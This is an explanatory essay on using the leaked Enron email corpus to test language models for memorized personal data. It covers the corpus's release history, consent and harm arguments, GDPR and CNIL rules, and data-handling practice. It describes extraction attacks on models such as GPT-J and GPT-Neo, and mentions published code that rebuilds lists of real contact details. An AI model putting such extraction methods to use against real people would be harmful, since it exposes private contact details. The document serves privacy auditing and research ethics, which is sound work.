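# Using leaked personal data, such as the Enron emails, to test AI models for privacy leaks

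## How the Enron emails became a privacy test

The Enron corpus contains roughly half a million emails from about 150 people, mostly senior managers, at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that regulates wholesale trade in electricity and gas, put the emails on the internet in March 2003. For years computer scientists used them mainly to study how people write, sort and answer mail. More recently, researchers have also prompted language models to see whether they output personal details from the emails.

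Those details are personally identifiable information (PII), meaning anything that can be used to identify or contact a particular person, such as a name, email address, phone number or social security number. A language model, which is a program that continues text, picks up PII during training, when the developer runs it over an enormous amount of writing. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. To use the finished model, a person supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model adds a likely continuation one fragment at a time.

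A model mostly learns general things this way, such as grammar, facts and the usual shape of a letter. But it can also store specific strings from its training text. Suppose that text includes an email that ends "call Odile Farnborough on 555-0142" (Odile is an invented person). Given the words "call Odile Farnborough on", the model may produce her phone number. Storing the string is called memorization, and getting the model to output it is called extraction. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset, such as one company's correspondence, and the model can memorize that data too.

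When a model outputs a phone number, a tester can't tell from the number alone whether the model memorized it or made it up. A model trained on millions of emails can easily produce convincing details, and odile.farnborough@example.com looks right whether or not anyone ever had that address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which tested seven models, called this a key challenge and counted a leak only where an output matched a list of real values, known as the ground truth. A verified leak is an output that matches a real record in the training data and that the prompt did not supply. To verify one, the tester needs real personal details and the knowledge that they were in the training data, and few people have both. Developers of commercial models seldom publish what they trained on, and a hospital that trains a model on patients' records cannot share those records with outsiders to let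 them check the result.

This is why leaked data is appealing. It consists of real records that became public without the consent of the people in them. Such records get out in several ways. In a breach, an intruder takes records from a system. DataBreaches.net, a news site on the subject, reported one at the French agency Pajemploi that affected 1.2 million people. In an official release, a public body publishes records on purpose, as FERC did with Enron's. In accidental publication, someone releases more than they meant to. According to Swartz, in *The electronic records conundrum*, the first Enron release included a payroll document with every employee's social security number, although FERC had offered to leave such numbers out. Scraping is the automated copying of pages that anyone can open. The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, holds 227 GiB (about 244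 billion bytes) taken from an archive of web pages. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, did not count the writers of those pages as having consented.

### A regulator's release

On 13 February 2002, FERC told its staff to find out whether anyone had manipulated short-term electricity and gas prices in the western United States, where California had just come through an energy crisis. It was not investigating the accounting fraud for which most people remember Enron. At least 200 companies and other bodies handed over more than two terabytes of records. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022), a contractor put Enron's emails together over two weeks in May 2002.

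FERC kept the material confidential during the inquiry. In a notice on 5 March 2003, it gave everyone who had submitted records seven days to comment on a plan to publish them. Eighteen companies and organizations responded, as did a federal prosecutor in Texas, but Enron did not. In its *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003), issued on 21 March, FERC concluded that publication was "necessary and in the public interest" because it would let people examine the evidence behind the agency's upcoming decisions.

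Three respondents had objected to the release of employees' personal information, but the commissioners overrode the objections. They acknowledged that freedom-of-information law allowed them to withhold it and that they would usually be inclined to do so, but they judged that preparing redacted versions would take far too long. They gave companies three days, until 24 March, to send in redacted copies if they wanted information such as social security numbers kept out. One company supplied the details, but Enron again did not.

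The emails went online on 26 March 2003. Two days later Enron filed the first of seven motions asking FERC to take parts of them down, and worried employees called the agency's enforcement hotline. On 4 April Enron went to a federal appeals court. On 7 April the court turned down Enron's main petition but told FERC to remove the emails temporarily, and FERC announced the removal in a notice that day. Swartz reported that about a hundred Enron employees volunteered to search hundreds of thousands of messages for private ones.

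Companies and individuals asked FERC to withhold 141,379 documents permanently, or 124,697 after removing duplicate requests. FERC staff put everything else back online. Over the next ten months, staff read the flagged documents and FERC ruled on them in three batches, the last in its *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004).

| Date of order | Withheld permanently | Cleared for re-release |
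|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2003 | 5,128 | 12,057 |
| 23 December 2003 | 15,806 | 52,828 |
| 8 March 2004 | 8,151 | 30,727 |
| Total | 29,085 | 95,612 |

Less than a quarter of the flagged documents stayed off the web. The material withheld from the last batch included social security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations, personal photographs and spam. The final number may be somewhat higher, because FERC's *Order on Rehearing* (2004) lists requests from Enron to withhold a further 1,250 documents from the second batch and 275 from the third. More important for the later history, the review covered only documents that somebody had flagged. An email containing a contractor's social security number went back on the web if neither Enron nor the contractor had noticed it.

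A regulator gathered the emails for an inquiry into energy prices and made its own decision to publish them. Enron went to court to stop the release, but the case ended without a full hearing. The lawyer Nelson (2013), in *Roundup of Thoughts on the Enron Data Set PII*, concluded that the court may never have specifically approved the release, though it knew about the personal data when it refused to block it. Later descriptions are often unclear or wrong about this history. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, wrote of a "legal investigation concerning the Enron corporation", which a reader can easily take for a lawsuit. Gao and colleagues called it a criminal investigation, and Biderman and colleagues said it involved the Justice Department and Enron's accounting methods. *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* (2024) dates the release to May 2002, ten months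 too early.

### What "public domain" meant

Researchers often describe the emails as being in the public domain. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), for example, does so on the grounds that FERC released the text into the public record. Strictly, the phrase means that nobody holds copyright in a work, but it is also used loosely to mean that anyone can access it. FERC's order supports the loose sense. It ended the confidential treatment that companies had requested for their files, but it did not extinguish the rights of the people who wrote the emails or appear in them. In the catalogue record for its own copy, *Enron email dataset* (2015), the Library of Congress tells users that they must decide for themselves whether their use is legal, and that they may need permission from the holders of privacy rights as well as copyright.

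Most of the people mentioned in the emails had done nothing wrong at Enron, but the release let strangers read their mail. Hemminger (2005), in *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron*, called the release "an unusual move", and employees had no reason to expect it when they wrote about their children and finances from the office. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013), one former manager was most disturbed that complaints about staff and evaluations of job candidates had been published, and a candidate he had interviewed was upset to find the exchange online.

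Papers that use the corpus tend to say little about the ethics of doing so. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) has a two-sentence ethics statement: the corpus is public, and the researchers collected no new personal data. Both claims are true, but that doesn't settle whether using the emails is justified.

### Copies, versions and sizes

FERC had posted the emails in a format that researchers could not use. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000. Researchers at SRI International, a nonprofit institute, repaired them, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University made the result freely available on the web. The three institutions were then working together on CALO, a US military-funded project to build a software assistant, and until the Enron release they had been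 assembling much smaller collections of mail. Cohen later compared the corpus to yeast, which biologists study because they already know it so well. MIT Technology Review reported his estimate that, from 2010 on, about 30 papers a year cited the original description of the corpus.

These papers variously describe the corpus as 200,000, half a million, 600,000 or 1.6 million messages, mostly because they count it at different stages of cleaning. *SARA* (2024), a collection that researchers built from the emails to study search among sensitive documents, attributes much of the original's size to duplicates and unused folders. The university researchers also removed attachments, along with messages that employees asked them to delete. *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (Berry, Browne and Signer, 2007) gives the exact size of the version that Cohen distributed.

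| Messages | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.6 million | FERC's original release; some counts include other documents | *SARA*; MIT Technology Review; Swartz |
| 619,446 | The raw university copy, from 158 users | Klimt and Yang |
| 517,431 | The version that Carnegie Mellon distributed | Berry and colleagues |
| 252,759 | A database version by two other researchers, from 151 employees | *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* |
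| 200,399 | The raw copy without computer-made folders | Klimt and Yang |

The folders behind the last figure had names like "all_documents". Enron's software generated them, and many held duplicates of messages that the user had already filed elsewhere.

Two of the editors' changes affect privacy tests. They rebuilt broken email addresses as a name followed by @enron.com where they could, and otherwise put in a placeholder, no_address@enron.com. Some addresses in the corpus may therefore never have belonged to anyone, and a model that reproduces such an address shows memorization without revealing a way to contact a person. The editors have also continued to remove messages on request. The current Carnegie Mellon version dates from 7 May 2015, and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* used only that version, out of respect for those requests. Removing messages from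 the official copy does not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### What stayed in the files

A second family of copies comes from the Electronic Discovery Reference Model (EDRM), a group that sets standards for lawyers who search large electronic archives. EDRM repackaged FERC's data so that software companies could practise on them. In 2013, ten years after FERC released the data, a firm called BeyondRecognition found more than 7,500 unredacted items in EDRM's second version: social security numbers, credit card numbers, dates of birth, home addresses and phone numbers. Most belonged to Enron employees, but some belonged to their spouses and children or to outside contractors. *Lessons from EDRM/FERC/Enron Data Privacy Breaches* (2013), by Dissent, the pseudonymous writer behind DataBreaches.net, relayed these findings and offered an explanation that fits FERC's procedure: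 people had not identified and flagged every document containing a social security number, so some of those affected may never have known.

The finding was news to Nelson, but many people who worked with the files told her they had known about the personal data for years. The head of Nuix, a software company helping with the clean-up, said that EDRM had taken the data off its site the year before, but Dissent found on 3 May 2013 that EDRM still linked to a copy on Amazon's servers.

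Later that month Nuix published a cleansed version, with more than 10,000 items removed according to its notice, which ComplexDiscovery collected. EDRM has since withdrawn both of its uncleansed versions, according to Enron Data's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*. The newer release *enron ferc pst*, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, removes messages and attachments from the EDRM files but still describes the result as "risk-reduced" and doesn't guarantee complete de-identification. FERC's own copy also went offline. North-Best (2019) asked the agency for records about the release. In *Enron datasets*, she reported that FERC's contractor had told her the agency had removed the data "for review", and that archived web pages showed the data missing for years.

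The figure of 7,500 applies to the EDRM files, not to the Carnegie Mellon version, which has no attachments and is the one most research on language models uses. The Carnegie Mellon version still contains personal data, though. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) drew 3,294 pairs of a name and an email address from the Enron emails, and 3,113 pairs of a name and a phone number. The corpus is useful for a privacy test because the clean-ups left such pairs in.

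### Into the Pile

A tester needs a list of real details and knowledge that a model has trained on them. The Pile provided the second. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, assembled this 825 GiB collection of text from 22 sources and released it at the start of 2021. Gao and colleagues included the Enron emails because their other sources contained hardly any email. Their table of permissions lists the emails as public and compatible with the host's terms of service, but the column for the authors' consent is empty. They wrote that the employees "were not given the ability to consent".

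The Enron emails take up 0.88 GiB of the Pile, about a thousandth of the total, in 517,401 documents. Berry and colleagues counted 517,431 in 2007, thirty more. A few removals on request could account for the difference, though there is no explanation in either source. EleutherAI gave extra weight to smaller and better sources, so one pass through the Pile trains a model on the Enron emails about twice.

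Developers soon trained models on the Pile, including GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. For these models, testers could finally match a real phone number to the public training file that contained it. They can't do this for a model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

The Enron corpus closely matches the emails in the training set, but not perfectly. EleutherAI kept only the body of each email, which removed the sender and recipient lines, so an address survives only if it also appeared in the text, such as in a signature or a forwarded message. EleutherAI also held back about 10 GiB of the Pile from training, and a few emails will have been in that portion. For such reasons, *On the Privacy of LLMs* used as its ground truth only the addresses and phone numbers found in both the original emails and the Pile's processed copy. For example, if Odile's number appeared in her original email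 but EleutherAI's processing removed it, the test would not count a model producing it as a leak, because the model could not have learned it from the Pile.

The ground truth deserves the same scrutiny as the model. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* used ChatGPT to extract phone numbers and their owners' names from the emails and then, by its own account, kept only the nine-digit numbers. American phone numbers have ten digits, so either the description or the list contains an error, and a reader cannot tell which without seeing the data.

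Five years after the Pile appeared, the Enron emails remain the usual choice. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) returns to GPT-J and the emails to repeat earlier experiments under the same conditions. *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), a study of fine-tuning, also starts its benchmark from real Enron addresses, but derives each person's name mechanically from the part of the address before the @ sign. The address odile.farnborough@example.com would yield "Odile Farnborough" whether or not any email ever called her that. As the paper acknowledges, this makes the question and the answer resemble each other, so the researchers had to build further versions of the benchmark to separate what a model recalls from what it can work out from the name.

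## Deciding whether the data may be used: consent, harm and law

Anyone can download the Enron emails without giving a name or a reason, so it is up to the tester to decide whether to use them. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. The data is already public.
2. One more test adds little harm.
3. The results protect other people.
4. No substitute works as well.

If all four are true, the test does almost no harm to the people in the emails and gives others protection they could not get another way. Few papers make this argument explicitly. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) come close in *Money Over Morals*, a study of leaked chats from Conti, a criminal gang that locked companies' files and demanded money to unlock them. They reasoned that the chats were already widely available, that analysing them added minimal risk, and that society stood to gain. The argument is harder to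 make when the data comes from ordinary office workers and the people who wrote to them.

### Public without consent

FERC published the Enron emails without the consent of the people in them, many of whom may never have heard of the release. The fact that the emails are already public doesn't settle whether a stranger may use them for a new purpose.

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where someone shared the information. To describe a flow, one must say who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. Suppose Odile Farnborough emails her home number to a colleague so that he can call her about a late delivery. Both understand that he may call her, and perhaps that he may give the number to the driver.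 If a regulator then posts the email online, the number still concerns Odile, but anyone can now receive it and the terms on which she shared it no longer hold. A tester who puts the number on a list and prompts a language model for it creates another flow.

All of this holds even if the number was not a secret. Odile may also have known that her employer could read the message. Andrew Napolitano, a legal analyst, said of Enron's staff in an October 2003 broadcast, transcribed by Fox News (2015), that people who use email at work know their bosses could see it but never expected the public to.

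Under contextual integrity, a new flow of information that breaks the old norms can still be right if there are good enough reasons for it. FERC had such a reason for releasing the Enron emails, because it wanted the public to see the evidence behind its decisions. That reason doesn't cover testing a language model two decades later, so the tester needs a separate one.

The usual reason for not seeking consent is that nobody could ask everyone in the data for permission. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026), which examines the ethics of research on a public archive of scientific papers, accepts this reason. Contacting the people behind hundreds of thousands of submissions would be impractical, and many would not answer. That is a fair reason to look for a justification other than consent, but it does not show that people would have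 agreed, and the available evidence suggests otherwise. The paper cites a survey of Twitter users by Fiesler and Proferes, in which 61.2% did not know that researchers used tweets at all and 64.9% said researchers should not do so without permission. Respondents were much less comfortable with the study of a person's whole history than of single posts. Enron's employees, unlike these Twitter users, had not chosen to make their messages public, and the corpus contains whole mailboxes.

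Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* similarly objects that people whose writing was scraped from the web did not know companies would train models on it, and that few could have expected this before 2022. People writing emails in 2001 had even less reason to expect it.

### What one more test adds

Although many copies of the emails already exist, a privacy test can expose people further by gathering their scattered details in one place. A phone number somewhere in half a million emails is hard to find by accident. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) discusses this protection as "practical obscurity", in which a detail is open to everyone but so scattered among other data that hardly anyone comes across it.

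Most tests begin by gathering personal details from the leaked data. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) measured how three models leaked Enron contact details over ten-turn conversations. They first extracted 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from the corpus. Someone who wanted to misuse these details would find such a list more useful than the models. In the main experiment, only 18 to 28% of the new email-like strings and 21 to 40% of the new phone-like strings that the models produced were on the list. Without it, a stranger could not have told which of them were real.

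Pennekamp and colleagues call this effect amplification and find it at several stages of research. An automated search finds details that were buried in the data. Checking whether a detail is genuine can involve using it. Publication draws attention to the source, and examples or released files can lead readers to a specific person. Journalists also amplify leaks, as when the Fox News broadcast opened by reading two intimate messages from the Enron files to a national audience.

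The harm of a test depends heavily on which personal details it looks for, because some become less useful with age. A work address at Enron, which collapsed in 2001, is of little use to anyone now, and many of the phone numbers in the emails will have been reassigned. Social security numbers and dates of birth remain sensitive because they stay with a person for life. A tester can choose to look only for details that have lost most of their value.

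A second answer, also true, is that one tester achieves nothing by staying away, because the copies will remain online anyway. But every tester can say this, and together they have made the corpus a standard benchmark, which gives people a reason to host it, convert it and build new lists from it. A list built from a copy older than the May 2015 version may still contain details that Carnegie Mellon later removed on request. A single tester can't undo this, but can control whether the project leaves behind another list, another copy or a model that leaks more easily than before.

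### People who were never asked

Relatives, friends and outside contractors have the strongest complaint. Enron employees had at least accepted work accounts that the company could inspect, but an employee's sister who sent her new home number to one of those accounts had not agreed to anything. FERC invited comments only from those who had submitted records, and some of the personal details later found in the EDRM files belonged to employees' spouses and children.

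Testers can't now get consent from the people outside Enron whose data is in the emails, but they can leave most of them out with little loss to the test. A list restricted to enron.com addresses excludes most outsiders. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* used such a list, though its purpose was to build a clean test. Phone numbers are harder to filter, because a number in the body of an email may belong to anyone. A tester who can't tell an employee's number from a relative's has a reason to leave out phone numbers altogether.

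### Who gains from the results

The third premise holds only if the test produces a result that somebody can use, as some tests do. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* found that further training on harmless factual questions made models more likely to reproduce addresses they had already memorized. A developer who knows this can test for leaks again after such training, which protects people including many whose details are in no public corpus.

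A careless test may use real people's details without protecting anyone. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* argues that most of the leakage reported in earlier work came from hints in the prompt, such as a name that closely resembles the address. With those hints controlled, recovery fell to nearly zero across 32 languages. A test that mistakes good guesses for memory gives a misleading result, so whether the test is ethical depends partly on its design. However, exposing this problem also required further work with real personal details.

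Even with a good test, the people who bear the risk are seldom the people who benefit. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, sets out four ethical principles for computer research: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. The four-premise argument covers beneficence, because it weighs harm against benefit, but it leaves out justice, which requires sharing burdens and benefits fairly. The same few thousand people in the Enron emails have served as test material for the whole field because their employer came under investigation.

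### When a substitute would do

Instead of using leaked data, testers can plant invented strings, known as canaries, in the training text, write synthetic records, or license private data from people who agreed. Once a model has been trained, it is too late to plant anything in its training data, and a tester who wants to know what it memorized about real people has to look for real details. But a tester who is going to train or fine-tune the model can invent the data. In that case the fourth premise needs a specific defence, such as evidence that invented emails would give different results from real ones in this experiment. Convenience, or the wish to compare results with an earlier paper, is a weaker ground.

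These premises support only limited use of the data. There is a good case for running a well-controlled test of whether an existing model reveals old work addresses and publishing only the counts, but a weak one for fine-tuning a new model on unredacted mail to see whether it reveals social security numbers.

### How other leaked data reached researchers

Data can become public in better and worse ways, and it helps to compare Enron with other cases.

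In 2006 the internet company AOL released a sample of search queries from more than 650,000 users for research. It had disguised their identities, but *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research* (Tonetto, Mohan and colleagues, 2024) reports that others soon identified some of them and that newspapers covered it. As with Enron, an organization released the data deliberately and without the consent of the people in it, though AOL had at least tried to hide who they were. Deleting the names from emails may therefore not make them safe to use, because what a person writes about can be enough to identify them.

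Password dumps are stolen data that researchers use to study, for instance, how accurately a website's strength meter rates a password. A password alone reveals little about its owner, but with an email address it could give someone access to an account. With stolen data, unlike the Enron emails, there is also a worry that researchers are benefiting from a crime. Tonetto and colleagues summarize two reviews of such work. Thomas and colleagues (2017) rebutted some common arguments for using data of illicit origin, and called on researchers and publishers to take more responsibility. Ienca and Vayena (2021), who looked at hacked data in machine learning, advised weighing the risks and benefits of each dataset, and being open about how it was obtained and what was done with any personal information. Both pieces of advice apply equally to the Enron emails, even though they were not stolen.

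Even the Conti chats, which seem the easiest case, raise ethical concerns. A Ukrainian security researcher leaked them in February 2022, after Russia's invasion. The members wrote under pseudonyms, and Gray and colleagues, who worked from the Menlo Report, found no PII in the part they analysed. They did not try to unmask anyone, and they left out real names that were already public. However, they published 666 labelled Bitcoin addresses, most of them linked to salaries and expenses, and noted that many salary payments went to exchanges that check their customers' identity. An exchange or the police can therefore identify the owner of an address that means nothing to most readers. The researchers also reported that some recruits did not know they were working for criminals.

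DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web, published as a table of links for training AI models. Nobody stole it, and its makers took some precautions, such as using software to blur faces. In 2025, Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of it and found credit cards, passports and birth certificates. They estimated that the full collection holds at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people with an online presence, and at least 100 million faces that the software had missed. By then, people had downloaded DataComp's datasets more than two million times. Getting data removed from such collections can be hard. When a person found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

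Pennekamp and colleagues studied an archive of data that people had published themselves. Scientists who post papers on arXiv usually upload the source files too, and many are surprised that arXiv makes these public. The files contain private comments, passwords and links to unprotected documents, and arXiv generally does not let authors remove them. Of the three teams that searched these files, two opened a sample of the linked documents and warned affected authors, while the third did neither. None of the teams tried any of the passwords. Pennekamp and colleagues concluded that public availability should be the starting point for ethical reasoning, even for material that people uploaded under their own names.

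The Enron emails fall somewhere in the middle. Using them doesn't reward a thief, and a public body released them for a stated purpose. But the people in the emails had less choice than the scientists, who did the uploading themselves, and they are much easier to identify than the members of Conti.

### What recent papers say about ethics

Two 2026 papers tested models for the same Enron details but justified it differently. Khaderi and colleagues point out that the corpus has been on the public record since FERC released it and is a standard benchmark. They did not submit the study to an ethics board, on the grounds that it used only public data and involved no human participants. In the full ethics statement of *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Renfei Zhang and Niloofar Mireshghallah also mention the public release, but they add that they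 still treat the information as sensitive and that the people in the corpus did not consent to its release.

The two teams acted more alike than their reasoning suggests. Both published totals and no real contact details. They differed mainly in what else they released. Zhang and Mireshghallah withheld their list of 200 targets and the retrained models, because either would make the addresses easier to obtain. As a result, nobody outside the team can confirm that the targets were well chosen. Khaderi and colleagues did not distribute their list but did publish the code that rebuilds it from the emails, so that others can check their work. Anyone with that code can also produce 192,080 real contact details in an afternoon or so.

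| Study | Data | Ethics board | What the researchers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaderi and colleagues | Enron addresses and phone numbers | Not consulted | The models' replies, and the names and digits in examples |
| *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* | Enron addresses | None mentioned | The target list and the retrained models |
| Hong and colleagues | Web images and captions | Did not consider it human subjects research | The original images and anything pointing to them |
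| Gray and colleagues | Conti chats | None mentioned in the ethics section | Members' real names |

Ethics boards offer little guidance on whether leaked data may be used. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey of staff at 59 American boards that found no consensus on which studies of online data need review. They also cite an analysis of 727 studies of Reddit, only 13.9% of which mentioned ethics review. Hong and colleagues' board did not ask to oversee their study, and they wrote that approval alone would not have made it ethical.

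### What the law requires

In the United States, the main rule for research on people is the Common Rule, which covers studies that federal agencies carry out or fund. It exempts the reuse of identifiable private information that is publicly available. A researcher testing models on the Enron emails would normally fall under this exemption or be told, as Hong and colleagues were, that the work does not count as human subjects research. Either way, the researcher needs no consent from the people in the emails. The exemption concerns only oversight, so an exempt study may still do harm. Pennekamp and colleagues cite Metcalf and Crawford's argument that the exemption rests on an outdated assumption, since data science is often research about people even when no one takes part in it.

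According to Hong and colleagues, the privacy laws of California and Oregon also exclude publicly available information, including information lawfully made available from government records. The Enron emails, which FERC released, seem to fit that description. California's law applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue, so it would not cover most university laboratories.

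European law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and has no general exception for public data. It applies to organizations established in the EU wherever the people in the data live, so a laboratory in Munich that builds a list of Texans' phone numbers has to comply. The laboratory needs either consent or one of five other legal bases. It needs a further ground for sensitive details such as health, religion or political opinions, which are bound to appear in whole mailboxes. One such ground covers details that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but it does not help with the Enron emails, because a regulator published them.

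The GDPR also relaxes some rules for scientific research. Researchers may generally reuse data collected for another purpose. They need not inform each person individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. In return, they must adopt safeguards, above all using no more personal data than the work requires. If they can reach the same result without identifying anyone, they must do it that way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its definition of personal data and its treatment of research, so a tester should check which text is in force when the work begins.

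A private organization that has no consent will usually rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how this applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). The test has three steps. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the use of the data must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve. Third, people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it, which depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data is online at all. These steps follow the ethical argument quite closely. A tester who can explain why synthetic records would not answer the question has already done most of the second step.

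France's data protection authority, the CNIL, deals directly with leaked datasets. In CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), it tells developers not to reuse a public dataset that somebody assembled in a manifestly unlawful way, and gives a data leak as its example. It recommends that they check four things and keep a record:

- The description of the dataset names its source.
- The dataset does not plainly result from a crime, and no authority has ordered its removal or banned its use.
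- There is no glaring doubt that it is lawful, and its documentation explains how the data was collected.
- It contains no sensitive data or data about offences, or else the developer has made further checks.

CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) makes clear that these checks are in addition to the legal basis. The advice is for people who train models, so it applies directly to a tester who fine-tunes on leaked data. It is also a sensible standard for one who only compares a model's output with a list. Records from a breach like the one at Pajemploi would fail the second check. The Carnegie Mellon version of the Enron emails would probably pass the first three, although the tester should record the appeals court's temporary removal order in 2003. The emails would need further work to pass the fourth. If someone in the data later reports a problem with its lawfulness,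 the CNIL expects the user to investigate.

### Why regulators care about extraction

The EDPB's opinion also gives extraction tests a legal role. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but the EDPB does not treat every trained model as anonymous. Although a model consists of numbers and holds no readable records, someone may still be able to extract personal data from it. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that anyone could extract the data of the people it was trained on, and an equally insignificant likelihood that a user could obtain such data through prompts, whether on purpose or by accident. An authority has to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model's internals. It may expect tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only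 a company's staff can reach.

Tests on real data are an obvious source of evidence for such a claim, which strengthens the third premise. But the standard is hard to meet with the results that papers usually report, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for *any* person in the training data. A test might find that a model reproduces one address in a thousand. That average is low, but it doesn't show that the likelihood was insignificant for the person whose address was reproduced. If a test finds no leaks, it shows only that the prompts it used didn't extract the data it was looking for.

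Personal data in law also covers more than verified leaks. The EDPB includes inaccurate details that a model infers about someone. If a model makes up a phone number and attaches it to Odile's name, a careful tester will not count it as a leak, but a regulator could still treat it as her personal data.

Under the opinion, an organization that deploys someone else's model containing personal data should first make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully, considering factors such as the source of the data and any ruling by a court or authority. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running it.

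### Handling the data

A tester who decides to go ahead should start by collecting less data. Testers seldom need social security numbers, bank details or home addresses to learn whether a model memorizes, so the extraction script should discard them before anyone sees them. The CNIL suggests a small pilot with invented or anonymized data, which will catch most bugs before real details are involved. How many email addresses the tester needs depends on the prompt. If the tester gives a name in each prompt and asks for that person's email address, 200 pairs of names and addresses may be plenty. If the tester asks for any email addresses the model has memorized, the list to check against must be long, because the model could output any address on it.

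The list and the model's outputs need the same protection, because the outputs of a successful test contain real details. Hong and colleagues kept their images, and anything that could lead back to them, on a secure server. Only the people who run the test should have access, and the files should have a deletion date. Storing the details as hashes, which are scrambled versions, gives limited protection. For example, there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all and look for matches.

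Real personal details should not be sent to other companies' services. If a prompt contains the opening of a real email, the company running the model receives that text and may keep it. Khaderi and colleagues avoided this by running every model on their own machines. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* used ChatGPT to build its phone list, which sent private text to OpenAI. Closed models can't be tested locally, because they run only on their owners' computers. Someone who has to test one should get a written promise that the provider will not store the prompts or train on them, and should send as little real text as possible.

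A tester should never check whether a detail is real by using it. Ringing a number that a model has produced would disturb whoever answers and would not show whether the number was in the training data, which the tester can check against the ground truth. It is harder to decide whether to tell people that a model leaks their details. Pennekamp and colleagues point out that a warning can distress people who can't act on it, and Odile can't remove her number from a model. The developer may be able to act, so the tester should normally report the leak to the developer first.

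Removal requests are easy to respect if testers plan for them. Testers should start each new project from the current Carnegie Mellon version of the Enron emails, and check any old list of test cases against it before reusing the list. Giving a contact address in the paper also helps, because people who recognize their own case can then ask to be taken off the list.

Published results should be totals. If a paper needs an example, an invented one is safest, because a real one is hard to mask well. Khaderi and colleagues shortened an email address in their text but left a first name, the initial of the surname and the company's domain, which may be enough for anyone with a staff directory to identify the person. Hong and colleagues were more careful. They reworded captions, added false details and searched for the altered text to make sure it did not lead back to the original. Totals can also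 identify people when the groups are small. If a table shows that a model leaked the home number of one employee in a three-person office, the other two can work out whose it was.

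## Finding out whether the model has already seen the data

After deciding to use the Enron emails, a tester needs to find out whether the model was trained on them, because one kind of test requires a model that was and another requires a model that wasn't.

An audit of a model's original training looks for personal details that the model memorized from its developer's data. The emails are useful for this audit only if they were in that data. A model that never trained on Odile Farnborough's phone number can't leak it, so a score of zero would be no evidence that the model is safe.

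A fine-tuning test has a different purpose, which is to find out whether a model would leak a company's correspondence after further training on it. The tester fine-tunes a model on the Enron emails as a stand-in for that correspondence and counts the details that the model reveals. If the model had already memorized some of those details, the tester will wrongly attribute those leaks to fine-tuning. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test data in a model's earlier training.

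How much a tester can find out depends on what the developer has published.

### When the training data is public

If a model was trained on the Pile, the tester can search the Pile for the emails. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) tested three sizes of GPT-Neo, whose training data was known to include the Enron emails. The Pile's processing removed some details from the emails, so each detail is still worth checking separately, as *On the Privacy of LLMs* did.

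The tester should also note whether the model's training data contained duplicates, because repetition makes memorization more likely. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested Pythia models. Some models in that family were trained on the full Pile, which contains repeated Enron emails, and others on a version without duplicates.

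For the same study, the researchers needed emails that Pythia had not trained on, to measure how often the model would appear to recover text outside its training data. They used a 2007 collection built for spam research. When they read the emails, they found that many of the non-spam ones were news digests containing whole articles, which were probably on the web and so in the training data. They removed the digests and kept 2,000 emails.

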